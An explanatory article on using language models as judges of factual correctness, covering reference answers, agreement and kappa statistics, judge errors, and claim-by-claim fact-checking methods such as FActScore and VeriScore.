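# Language models as judges of whether a text is true, and how wording can mislead them

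## What a language model judge does

A language model judge is a large language model that receives a text and returns a verdict on it, such as "correct" or "incorrect", a score from 1 to 10, or a preference for one answer over another. Large language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, and a model that answers questions can also grade answers. Researchers use judges to score models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, and companies use them to evaluate the output of products already in use. Developers also train new models on a judge's verdicts. Judges do work that was previously done by human graders or simple rules for comparing words.

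Researchers now commonly use language models as judges, but few check the verdicts. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) reviewed 67 papers from 2020 to 2026 on measuring a language model's uncertainty about its own answers. Such research has to establish which answers were right. The most common method was a model judge, used in 26 of the papers (38.8%); six papers used human labels. Of the 61 papers that automated the decision, only 14 compared the automatic verdicts with human ones.

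### From word overlap to model judges

The older way to grade an answer automatically is to compare its words with those of a reference answer known to be correct. Exact match counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to the reference. ROUGE-L, originally a score for summaries, finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order and converts its length to a number between 0 and 1.

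Both methods fail on paraphrase. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) gives the example of a question about a goalkeeper's sport, where the reference answer is "association football" and the model answers "soccer". Both methods count this as a complete failure. ROUGE can also easily accept a wrong answer. "The bridge opened in May 1937" shares five of its six words with "The bridge opened in May 1932", which gives a ROUGE-L of 0.83, and a common rule accepts anything above 0.3. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested that rule on 200 answers that three people had also labelled. ROUGE had an agreement score of 0.142 with the human labels, compared with 0.723 for a model judge. The sample deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and the model judge disagreed, so the gap on ordinary answers is probably smaller.

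The older scores hardly apply to open-ended requests, such as writing a travel blog post about Hawaii, because these have no single right answer. In June 2023, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues took up this problem in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* and gave the practice of using a language model as a judge its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge". Others had already tried it, as had several of the same researchers in an earlier blog post, but nobody had systematically compared it with human judgment. The group wrote MT-bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and opened Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between answers from two anonymous models. On MT-bench, excluding ties, OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, trace the practice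 to this work and describe its rapid adoption afterward.

But the experts in that comparison chose the answer they preferred, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that they had combined accuracy, relevance and creativity into a single measure. The result therefore supports using language model judges as a stand-in for people's preferences, but it is much weaker evidence that the judges can tell true from false.

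### One judgment from input to output

For *Beyond Case Law*, a study of Korean fire-safety law, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) collected 876 questions that people had sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency through a government petition site. The agency's official reply to each question served as the reference answer. Various language models answered the same questions, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, judged their answers.

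The judge's input is one continuous text that begins with an instruction to act as an expert grader and reply with a single character, 1 if the answer is factually correct and sufficiently comprehensive relative to the official answer and 0 if not. The question, the official answer and the candidate answer follow. One question was whether a vehicle ramp open to the outside air has any places that need no fire detectors. The official answer was that the ramp may fall under an exemption for places where outside air flows through, and that the asker should settle the details with the local fire station. The candidate answer listed eight kinds of exempt place from the technical standard, including places where outside air flows through. The judge returned 0, but the human raters marked the answer correct.

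The judge produced that 0 without looking up the law. A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The verdict is one of those tokens. Some judges also receive evidence, such as the text of the statutes. This one did not, so it could only compare the candidate answer with the official reply and with whatever the model had retained from its training. Wording can mislead the judge because the model processes the candidate answer together with the instruction and the official reply, so the verdict can depend on the answer's length, tone and phrasing as well as its content.

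### Written verdicts and probabilities

Zheng and colleagues described three formats. In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two answers or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer. Reference-guided grading adds a reference answer to the input, as in the fire-safety study. A judge can also have more than two verdicts to choose from. The judge in *The Illusion of Progress* could also classify an answer as a refusal, and *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined judges with four options, including "conflicting".

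A written verdict discards information. A judge that gives "yes" a probability of 0.51 and a judge that gives it 0.99 will normally both write "yes". Where the software exposes the probabilities, a researcher can read them directly. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses this formula:

$$p_{\text{yes}} = \frac{Y}{Y + N}$$

Here $Y$ is the total probability the model assigns, at the verdict's position, to all tokens that count as a yes (for instance "Yes" and "yes"), and $N$ is the same total for no. If the yes tokens have a total probability of 0.54, the no tokens 0.36 and unrelated tokens the remaining 0.10, the result is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36) = 0.6.

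The same approach works for scores. Suppose a judge scores two answers from 1 to 9. For the first, it gives a probability of 0.6 to a score of 7 and 0.4 to an 8. For the second, it gives 0.6 to a 7 and 0.4 to a 4. The most likely score is 7 for both answers, but the probability-weighted averages are 7.4 and 5.8. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared using the most likely score with using the average on two collections of human preferences. The average did better in 92 of 120 cases. Much of the gain came from breaking ties. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B as judge, the most likely scores tied on 35% of the pairs in one collection, and the average was 69% accurate on those pairs.

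The probability means less when the judge explains itself first, and even a value of 0.99 is then no evidence that the case was clear. Wang and colleagues found that written reasoning always narrowed the spread of the scores. When GPT-4o scored answers one at a time on a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation fell from 0.103 to 0.039 in one of the collections. *Cherry-pick Override* explains that such a judge has already decided in its written reasoning, and the verdict token only repeats that decision.

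Skipping the explanation and reading only the first token causes a different problem, because that token may not be a verdict. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, showed judges pairs of answers in both orders and asked for a single character. On one benchmark of technical questions, three Qwen3 models (small open models from Alibaba) would have opened with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of the pairs. Software that reads only the two permitted tokens extracts a verdict anyway. On about 90% of these pairs, that verdict flipped when the answers were swapped, so it depended on position and not content. In 827 of the 829 flips, it favored whichever answer came first. Even judges that did open with a verdict sometimes reached the opposite one after reasoning, on up to 5.5% of pairs depending on the model. The choice of method mostly changed accuracy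 by less than a point, because the judges were close to guessing on the affected pairs either way.

### Four questions behind the word "correct"

An instruction to decide whether an answer is correct can mean at least four things. Suppose someone asks how many planets orbit the Sun and a model answers "Eight." The answer key, from 2005, has "nine." The judge also has a 2006 news report on the astronomers' vote to remove Pluto from the list of planets, but the report does not give the number of planets left.

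The statement is true, but it doesn't mean the same as the reference answer. The report neither supports nor contradicts it, because it doesn't give a number of planets from which to subtract Pluto. Whether the answer is acceptable depends on the reader. It is good enough for a quiz, but someone who learned "nine" at school and wants to know what happened may find it useless.

A judge told to compare answers with the key should mark "Eight" wrong. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (2022) defines equivalence without reference to truth. A candidate answer is equivalent to the reference answer if the two are not completely different and the candidate contains at least as much relevant information and no more irrelevant information. Human raters who applied this definition judged 55% of the answers that failed exact match to be equivalent.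 Whether a passage supports a statement is also a separate question from whether the statement is true, since a passage can support a false statement or contain no evidence about a true one. For longer texts, judges usually check for support one claim at a time.

Acceptability is the easiest of the four to mistake for truth, because a fluent and thorough answer tends to look correct. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) cites earlier findings that judges favour answers that are long, are well formatted or express no doubt, though none of these features makes a statement true.

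The fire-safety study asked the same judge two of the questions about the same answers. When the models were given the relevant statutes, the judge graded 59.0% of GPT-4o's answers and 18.0% of Qwen3-8B's as correct against the official reply. Chae and colleagues also had the judge choose between each model's answer and the official one. It preferred GPT-4o's answer in 17.5% of cases and Qwen3-8B's in 17.4%, so the 41-point gap in correctness almost disappeared. Qwen3-8B scored well above GPT-4o on ROUGE-L, 39.0 to 26.5.

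### Agreement, error rates and kappa

Two of the study's authors graded GPT-4o's answers by hand to check how reliable the judge was. The table compares the judge's verdicts with theirs, as percentages of all items.

| | Human: correct | Human: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2 | 0.9 | 62.1 |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8 | 27.1 | 37.9 |
| Total | 72.0 | 28.0 | 100.0 |

Agreement is the share of answers on which the judge and the human raters reach the same verdict. Both marked 61.2% of the answers correct and 27.1% wrong, so agreement is 88.3%. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge marks correct. The raters marked 28.0% of all answers wrong, and the judge accepted 0.9 percentage points of these, or 3.2%. The false rejection rate is the share of correct answers that the judge marks wrong, here 10.8 out of 72.0 percentage points, or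 15.0%.

Raw agreement flatters a judge when one verdict is much more common than the other. A program that printed 1 every time, without reading anything, would agree with these raters on 72% of the items. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The observed agreement $p_o$ is 0.883. The chance agreement $p_e$ is what two raters would reach if they gave verdicts at random while each kept their own totals of accepted and rejected items. Both would accept an item with probability 0.621 × 0.720 = 0.447 and both would reject it with probability 0.379 × 0.280 = 0.106, so $p_e$ is 0.553. Kappa is then (0.883 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553), or about 0.74. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The program that always prints 1 scores exactly 0, and the two human raters reached a kappa of 0.88 with each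 other. The correction for chance can be much larger than it is here. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that a raw agreement of about 85%, excluding items the humans called a tie, corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48.

The judge in this study was strict. Chae and colleagues found that it rejected good answers mostly when the official reply was brief and the candidate gave more detail, as with the vehicle ramp. Some of the disagreement may come from the set-up, because the raters could check whether an answer was true against the legal documents, while the judge had only the official reply and could do little more than compare the answer with it. The low false acceptance rate should also be read with caution, because GPT-4o was grading its own answers and nobody had worded them to get past a judge.

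Neither agreement nor kappa distinguishes the two kinds of error. Swapping the 0.9 and the 10.8 in the table leaves agreement at 88.3% and kappa at 0.74, but it lowers the false rejection rate to 1.4% and raises the false acceptance rate to 28.5%. When Ilia and Aziz used automatic judges of varying quality to rank methods for measuring uncertainty, a judge's overall quality only coarsely predicted how badly its errors distorted the ranking. They traced part of the distortion to the kind of error the judge made.

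## Judging with and without a reference answer

A judge that has a reference answer only has to decide whether two texts give the same answer, which is usually much easier than deciding whether a statement is true. But many answers neither repeat the reference nor plainly contradict it, and the judge needs a rule for those.

### Vague, over-full and partly correct answers

Suppose the reference answer is "December 20". Under the rules for human graders in *Judging the Judges* (2024), "December" counts as wrong because it is too vague. "December 20, in Paris" counts as correct if the extra detail is not false, and so does a wordy reply that contains the right date.

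Developers write rules like these into a judge's instructions, but the rules vary widely. In *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark for models that search the web, the judge extracts one final answer from the response and compares it with the reference. It must not solve the problem itself or argue for another answer, and it must mark the response wrong if there is any ambiguity. In *ToolSmith* (2026), the judge reads long research reports and accepts a report that contains the correct answer anywhere and nothing that contradicts that answer. A report that gives two possible dates, one of them correct, would fail in *LiveBrowseComp* but might pass in *ToolSmith*, so accuracy scores from the two are not directly comparable.

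Some judges can give partial credit. *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark for agents that carry out tasks on websites, adds "partially correct" as a third verdict. When a question has several references and any one of them is acceptable, the judge compares the answer with each in turn and needs only one match. If the answer must contain all of them, the developers join them into one reference. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) uses numerical scores, with 1 for a match. If no other evidence settles the matter, an answer vaguer than the reference scores 0.85 and one that gives only some of the requested items scores 0.6. A response that offers several candidate answers scores 0.25.

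People may use a different standard from a model judge when deciding whether an answer is acceptable. For example, Chae and colleagues' strict fire-safety judge could reject a vague answer that a human rater would accept.

### When the reference is incomplete

Even a careful list of reference answers omits some correct ones. To measure how often this happens, Feng and colleagues drew 998 answers from EVOUNA, a public collection of short answers that five systems gave to factual questions. Its labels are based on comparing each answer with a list of references. Two people checked 400 of the answers against the facts, without seeing the references. The researchers estimated that about 30% of the answers labeled incorrect were true, and only about 4% of those labeled correct were false. A match with the reference is therefore strong evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is much weaker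 evidence that it is wrong.

A judge that sees only the reference answers rejects correct answers that the references omit. In an earlier sample of 624 answers, a judge giving yes-or-no verdicts accepted 5 wrong answers and rejected 66 correct ones, mostly where the references were incomplete.

Feng and colleagues built a grader called FactForm to give such answers credit. It accepts any answer that matches the references and checks the rest against a short factual note drawn from Wikipedia. The software writes this note from the question alone, so the answer's wording cannot influence the evidence. On a scale from 0 to 1, FactForm withheld an average of 0.082 credit from correct answers, compared with 0.198 for the yes-or-no judge, but it gave wrong answers an average of 0.073, compared with 0.027. The gain came entirely from answers that the collection labels incorrect. Plain reference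 matching did better on those it labels correct. With a different model, GPT-6.1 Terra, as the judge, FactForm's average error was no lower than that of the ordinary judges, so the benefit may not carry over to every judge.

References cause the most trouble when a task has many acceptable answers. A reference summary, for example, is only one of many good summaries of a news article. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, asked a judge to find the errors in news summaries. When the judge checked them against the article, it wrongly flagged 31% of the correct sentences. Adding a correct, human-written summary of the same article raised this to 70%. The researchers think the judge treated a sentence as unsupported whenever the reference summary left out its content.

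The same researchers found that a reference answer helped on questions with only one right answer. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's success rates on correct and on wrong answers, so guessing scores 0.5. The judge scored 0.645 with neither a reference nor background material, 0.852 with the background material and 0.919 with the reference. Part of that last gain comes from matching text, because a correct answer to such a question largely repeats the reference.

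### When the reference contradicts the judge

A reference can also conflict with the judge's own belief, the answer it would give from its training. *Judging Against the Reference* creates this conflict on purpose. For a question whose answer is the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, the researchers replace the reference with another name. A random swap might use Joyce John II, who is not a footballer, while a plausible swap might use Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper. They then give the judge two candidate answers, one naming Buffon and one naming the replacement. A judge that follows the reference should accept the replacement and reject Buffon.

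The researchers ran this test on thirteen judges, using four sets of questions. On school science questions with random swaps, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, and the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, fell from 96.0% to 36.2%. The judges did worst on answers that matched the new reference, which they often rejected. When the researchers instead chose a reference that agreed with the judge's own mistaken belief, accuracy fell almost not at all, so the judges could evidently follow the instructions. Accuracy fell more when the replacement was a famous person, and less on questions about facts that change quickly.

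Rewriting the instructions helped only partly. A more direct instruction cut GPT-4o's loss on the science questions from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2 points with random swaps but reduced it from 22.0 points to 17.8 with plausible swaps.

*Judging Against the Reference* concludes that greater capacity does not remove the problem. That conclusion holds for size, since some larger models did worse than smaller ones from the same family, but it fits the newer models less well. GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points. On the science questions with random swaps, a version of Qwen-3-30B that reasons before it answers lost 13.8 points, while the ordinary version lost 49.3.

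Whether a judge is wrong to ignore the reference answer depends on what the verdict is for. If an outdated answer key lists nine planets, a judge that accepts "eight" has failed to follow its instructions to grade against the key, even though the answer it accepted is true.

A judge can also make the opposite mistake and trust the supplied material too much. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) had judges check whether an answer cited a technical standard that was still in force. The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of the old standard and its successor, and sometimes also a line from an official-looking record of replacements. For 24 standards, the researchers had deleted the replacement from the record, so the line wrongly listed the old standard as in force. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of the 24 outdated citations without the line but only 1 with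 it. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9 and Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9. The number caught also dropped when the line stated only that the record listed no replacement, which was true of the altered record.

When the line was called an unverified note, or the judges were warned that the record was incomplete, these three judges caught most of the errors that the record had made them miss, but they also raised some false alarms. Shah and colleagues could not establish why the judges followed the record. One possible reason is that a model has strong associations with Buffon and weak ones with the status of a particular technical standard, which would fit the finding about famous names. Relying on a reference is difficult in practice because a judge that follows it faithfully also reproduces its errors.

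### Questions the judge cannot answer

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for the math and reasoning questions in MT-bench. They found that 15 had a wrong final answer or invalid reasoning.

The group corrected these references and had finance professionals write 160 more questions with answers, each taking about an hour to create and check. Six models answered all 200 questions, and human experts graded the 1,200 responses, marking a response wrong if it contained any mistake. Five of the six models also served as judges. Each judge graded the responses with no reference, with its own answer as the reference, and with the human-written reference. Because the experts had also graded the judges' own answers, the researchers could separate the questions a judge had answered correctly from those it had not. The table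 gives Cohen's kappa between judge and experts for responses graded one at a time.

| Judge | Judge's own answer to the question | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Correct | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, GPT-4o graded responses only slightly better than chance on questions it could not answer. Its own answer did not help as a reference because it was wrong. The human-written reference raised kappa to 0.81. Qwen 2.5 7B, a far smaller model, did better with that reference than GPT-4o did without one. The two judges failed on different questions, so their scores cover different responses, but Krumdick and colleagues report the same result when both grade the same set. *Reference-Guided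 Verdict* (2024) had already reported that a model given the reference could grade answers to a question it had got wrong.

A reference's correctness mattered more than whether a person had written it. On the questions that GPT-4o answered correctly, the human-written references gave an average kappa of 0.69 across the five judges, and GPT-4o's answers, which the experts had checked, gave 0.61. With no reference, kappa was 0.46. References that people had deliberately altered to contain an error lowered it to 0.21, so a slightly wrong reference was worse than none. Occasionally a judge detected the error and rejected the reference.

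A judge that cannot solve the problem and has no reference answer must rely mostly on how the answer looks. Most answers from current models look good even without an added persuasive explanation. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 judges rate responses to 5,000 prompts one at a time and found that the scores clustered near the top of the scale. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found that judges in three languages gave too much credit to wrong answers. Adding the reference changed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings. Where the researchers had human labels for comparison, the changes mostly moved the verdicts toward those labels.

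A judge without a reference can also be too strict. On Kumar and colleagues' single-answer questions, a judge given the question and the answer but no evidence flagged 54% of the correct answers, compared with 20% when it was given the answer without the question. The researchers suggest that the question led the judge to produce its own answer and use that as a reference. They cannot be sure, because the instructions also differed between the two conditions.

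### The perovskite solar cell study

The results in *No Free Labels* might be out of date, since GPT-4o was two years old in 2026. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) repeated the comparison with a much stronger judge and with answers that a program had computed, so no human grader's opinion was involved.

Perovskites are a family of crystalline materials used in experimental solar cells. The researchers computed the answers to 755 questions from 45,441 records of such cells, drawn from the scientific literature. Some answers are a single figure from one paper. Others are the highest efficiency on record, the number of papers that meet a condition, a median, a comparison of two materials or a trend over several years.

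Qwen3-14B answered every question in six set-ups. In one, called "closed-book", it had no access to any source. In four, it retrieved passages from papers in different ways. In the sixth, it also wrote database queries in SQL and ran them on the device records. Of the 4,530 answers, 20.4% were correct under fixed tolerances, such as 5% for a median.

Claude Opus 5.5, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B each graded all the answers under three conditions. In one, the judge had the computed answer and the tolerance. In another, it had the material the system had retrieved: up to eight passages and, for the SQL system, the queries and their results. In the third, it had only the question and the answer being graded.

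| Judge | What it saw | Kappa | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Accuracy it reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Reference | 0.982 | 0.1% | 2.3% | 20.1% |
| | Retrieved material | 0.576 | 8.9% | 33.2% | 20.8% |
| | Neither | 0.557 | 11.1% | 30.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Reference | 0.673 | 10.3% | 16.6% | 25.2% |
| | Retrieved material | 0.226 | 30.1% | 40.9% | 36.0% |
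| | Neither | 0.087 | 45.7% | 41.1% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reference | 0.621 | 17.0% | 7.3% | 32.5% |
| | Retrieved material | 0.248 | 25.6% | 44.5% | 31.7% |
| | Neither | 0.112 | 58.0% | 22.4% | 62.1% |

With the reference answer, Opus 5.5 made almost no mistakes. Without it, its kappa fell to 0.557, below the 0.621 that the weaker Qwen3-8B reached with the reference. The retrieved passages barely helped Opus 5.5, because eight passages cannot confirm a median drawn from hundreds of papers.

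With the retrieved material, Opus 5.5's verdicts gave an accuracy of 20.8%, close to the true 20.4%. Out of every 1,000 answers, about 204 were correct and 796 were wrong. The judge rejected 33.2% of the correct answers (68) and accepted 8.9% of the wrong ones (71). These errors nearly cancelled out in the total, so it marked 207 answers correct even though 139 of its 1,000 verdicts were wrong.

The errors cancelled only because wrong answers were about four times as common as correct ones. Had half the answers been correct, the same two error rates would have given a reported accuracy of about 38%. Statistical methods can correct an average for known error rates, but they don't correct the individual verdicts.

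The SQL system was the best of the six, with a true accuracy of 52.6%, but its mistakes were the hardest for Opus 5.5 to detect. Without a reference or retrieved material, the judge accepted 46.6% of this system's wrong answers and estimated its accuracy at 66.4%. It accepted between 6% and 11% of the wrong answers from systems that retrieved only text. A faulty SQL query still returns a precise figure, and a reader who sees only the resulting sentence has little reason to doubt it.

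When the judge could see the SQL system's queries and their results, its false acceptance rate for that system fell to 26.0%. It could then find errors in the code, such as a mean where the question asked for a median. But it also rejected 24.2% of the system's correct answers, so the wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers again cancelled out, and it reported an accuracy of 52.2%. With the reference answer, it accepted only 0.8% of the wrong answers.

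**Ranking systems.** Benchmarks are often used mainly to rank systems, and ranking six systems means ordering 15 pairs. Opus 5.5 ordered all 15 correctly with the reference, but got one wrong with the retrieved material and two wrong with neither. The small judges did far worse. Without a reference, Qwen3-14B got 7 of the 15 pairs wrong, about as many as random guessing would.

Both small judges ranked the closed-book system first, although it was right only 4.2% of the time. Qwen3-14B accepted 67.9% of the system's wrong answers and Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3%, so their verdicts must have given it accuracies of at least 65% and 87%. Qwen3-14B was grading answers it had written itself, from the same memory it used to judge them. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges accept their own wrong answers more often than those of other models, especially without a human-written reference. This may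 explain part of the result, but not all of it, because Qwen3-8B had not written the answers and accepted even more of them.

On questions about comparisons and trends, which require hundreds of papers, Opus 5.5 was close to chance without a reference, with a kappa of at most 0.09. With the reference, it reached 0.90 and 0.92. Without a reference, it also made mistakes on questions about a single figure in a single paper, accepting 35.0% of the wrong answers when given no other material and 30.0% when given the retrieved passages. A paper on solar cells reports many efficiencies, including those of control devices, and a passage may not make clear which one the question is about.

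Some of the errors may come from missing rules rather than missing facts. Only the judge with the reference also had the tolerance, and some questions are ambiguous without further rules, such as whether a record efficiency may come from a cell that stacks several light-absorbing layers. Han and colleagues also found problems in their own data. Thirteen records have implausibly high efficiencies, and at least seven of them come from papers on cells for indoor light. Six of the 755 answers depend on these records, and leaving those six out changed kappa by no more than 0.005. A more important limit is that one modest model wrote every answer, and most were wrong. The gap could be larger or smaller for answers from a better model.

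### Stronger judges and judges that can search

A better judge can answer more questions, so it should need a reference less often. The perovskite results partly support this. Given only the question and answer, Opus 5.5 reached a kappa of 0.557, while the small judges reached about 0.1. But Opus 5.5 still lacked information that even a more skilled judge could not have supplied.

Kumar and colleagues tested this more directly, with three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. The judges had to decide whether a document supported each of 1,100 claims. Their balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The cheapest judge with the document therefore did much better than the most expensive, Claude Opus 4.8, without it. Part of the gap is built into the task, because nobody can reliably say whether an unseen document supports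 a claim.

In a more everyday example from the same work, someone asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. A system given three retrieved passages replied that the passages did not contain enough information. A judge given only this reply found no error in three attempts. The reply sounded careful, as a good answer should when the information is missing. When the judge was also given the passages, it found that one of them gave a price per square foot.

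A judge that lacks information could look it up. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) built judges that search only when they are too uncertain. The judge first gives a verdict without searching, and the software measures the judge's uncertainty from the probabilities of the verdict tokens. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, the software searches the web with the original question and the judge decides again using the top three results. If the judge is still too uncertain, it gives no verdict. The researchers set the thresholds on answers with known labels, so that the share of wrong verdicts among those given stays below a chosen limit.

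When up to 20% of its verdicts were allowed to be wrong, Qwen3-8B could judge 7% of one set of answers to common web-search questions from memory, and 82% with search. With a limit of 5%, no judge could give a verdict on more than 2% of the answers to HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from several pages. Search also made the judge more uncertain in 14% to 29% of cases. The judges were small models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, and another language model labeled the answers by comparing them with references. A frontier model would probably do better on the same questions.

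Web search suits questions whose answer is stated on some page. No page gives the median efficiency of a particular group of perovskite cells. A judge would need the device records and would have to compute the median itself, producing its own reference answer. In *No Free Labels*, a judge's own answer worked as a reference when it was right but was of little use when it was wrong. Opus 5.5 would presumably compute many of the perovskite answers correctly, but Han and colleagues did not let it query the records, so its error rate with access to them has not been measured.

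## Checking a long text claim by claim

A single verdict is of little use for a long text. If a model writes a biography with thirty statements and gets four of them wrong, a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" doesn't show how many statements are wrong or which ones. Even a sentence can be too large a unit to judge. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) counted about 4.4 pieces of information per sentence in biographies by ChatGPT, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. Long texts also rarely come with a reference answer. The usual solution is to split the text into claims, look for evidence on each one and report the share that the evidence supports. This share is called the text's factual precision.

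To check a long text, a language model first lists its claims. Each claim must then be made clear enough to understand on its own. For example, "His notable film credits include The Game", from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, can't be checked until "His" is changed to "Lanny Flaherty's". Next, the software searches for evidence, often using the claim itself as the query. A judge reads the claim alongside the search results and decides whether they support it. Finally, the software combines the verdicts into a score.

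Checking a text this way takes time. *VeriFastScore* (2025) reports that VeriScore, a widely used version of the method, takes around 100 seconds to check an average response of 14 sentences. Such a response yields 23 claims and needs about 60 model calls and searches.

### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

FActScore covers biographies and uses Wikipedia as its source. Min and colleagues chose them because the method assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally and that the source does not contradict itself. Freelancers checked generated biographies of 183 people. Factual precision was 42.5% for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for the search engine Perplexity.

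The human checks cost $4 per biography, so the researchers also built automatic versions. When ChatGPT judged its own biographies without evidence, they scored 90.1%. Adding Wikipedia passages lowered this to 65.1%, much closer to the human figure of 58.3%. Min and colleagues report an error below two percentage points for their best versions, but no version achieved that for all three systems. The version that came within 0.4 points of the human score for ChatGPT was 9.9 points too low for Perplexity.

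SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, extended the method to other subjects in 2024. It replaced Wikipedia with Google Search and, after extraction, added one step that rewrites vague references such as "his" and another that discards claims irrelevant to the question. SAFE also added a measure of recall, because a model can reach high factual precision by writing very little.

In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected that SAFE extracted too much. Its claim lists included "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number", and it split a description of Longwood House, a Napoleonic museum, into four overlapping claims. SAFE's relevance check also removed some claims worth checking. VeriScore has no relevance check and extracts only claims about events or states that evidence could confirm or refute, leaving out advice, opinion and fiction. The extracting model also sees the neighboring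 sentences, so it can fill in names as it extracts each claim. Three raters compared the claim lists from both methods and preferred VeriScore's in 93% of 360 judgments.

VeriScore's judge labels each claim "supported" or "unsupported", and it is easy to mistake "unsupported" for "false". When people checked 320 claims against the search results, the results supported 55%, contradicted 2.8% and left the other 42% unsettled. An unsupported claim is therefore usually one the search found too little evidence to settle, and it may well be true.

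Newer methods try to split the text less. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) keeps simple sentences whole. Its software maps the connections between the people, places and things in a sentence. If the map is compact and in one piece, the judge checks the entire sentence. Otherwise the judge checks each connection, and the software runs another search on any that remain unsettled. On average, across the five models tested as judges, this did better than the older methods. *TriQua* (2026) keeps details attached to the fact they qualify, so "Jensen Huang founded Nvidia in 1993" would remain one claim.

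### Precision, recall and padding

Let $T$ be the number of claims in a response and $S$ the number that the evidence supports. SAFE and VeriScore combine them as follows:

$$P = \frac{S}{T} \qquad R_K = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right) \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2 P R_K}{P + R_K}$$

$P$ is factual precision. $R_K$ is recall at $K$, where $K$ is the number of supported claims at which a response counts as complete. The final score, F1 at $K$, is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low whenever either is low.

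Suppose $K$ is 20 and a biography contains 25 claims, 15 of them supported. Precision is 15/25 = 0.60, recall is 15/20 = 0.75 and F1 is 0.67. If the model then adds ten true statements unrelated to the person, precision rises to 25/35 = 0.71, recall reaches its maximum of 1 and F1 rises to 0.83, although the reader has learned nothing more about the person.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, October 2026) gives the example of a model asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. The model replied that it had no information about him and then described garden designers in general. VeriScore counted claims such as "Garden designers consider the climate when designing gardens" as supported. Repetition can also raise the score. In another biography, VeriScore gave separate credit for two nearly identical claims that the subject was a community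 leader.

Amatya and colleagues had a language model label each claim as relevant or irrelevant to the request. For models that wrote long responses, filtering out the irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on Alpaca-Fact, a set of more varied factual requests. In the human-labeled version of FActScore, freelancers could mark a claim as irrelevant. These claims counted toward the total but not as supported, so padding a response with them lowered its score. The automatic versions had no such label.

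The choice of $K$ also affects the score, and there is no agreed rule for it. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims across all the responses they compare. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs VeriScore with GPT-5, uses the median number of supported claims instead. Under either rule, a model's score depends on which other models are in the comparison. The biographies from Amatya and colleagues' untrained model scored 0.331 when $K$ was 29, the median for a single model scored alone, and 0.442 when $K$ was 5. The lower $K$ came from a comparison that included several models that gave extremely short answers. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 with $K$ at 64 and 66.4 with $K$ at 178.

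### How reliable the claim verdicts are

Amatya and colleagues checked VeriScore's verdicts by having two of their co-authors independently label the same 300 claims. The two saw the search results but not the automatic labels. They agreed on whether the evidence supported a claim 78% of the time (kappa 0.50). VeriScore matched them on 84% of the claims they agreed on (kappa 0.65).

The 84% leaves out every claim on which the annotators disagreed, and those were probably the hardest, so it doesn't mean that VeriScore is more reliable than a person. VeriScore's agreement with the individual annotators was 80% and 75%.

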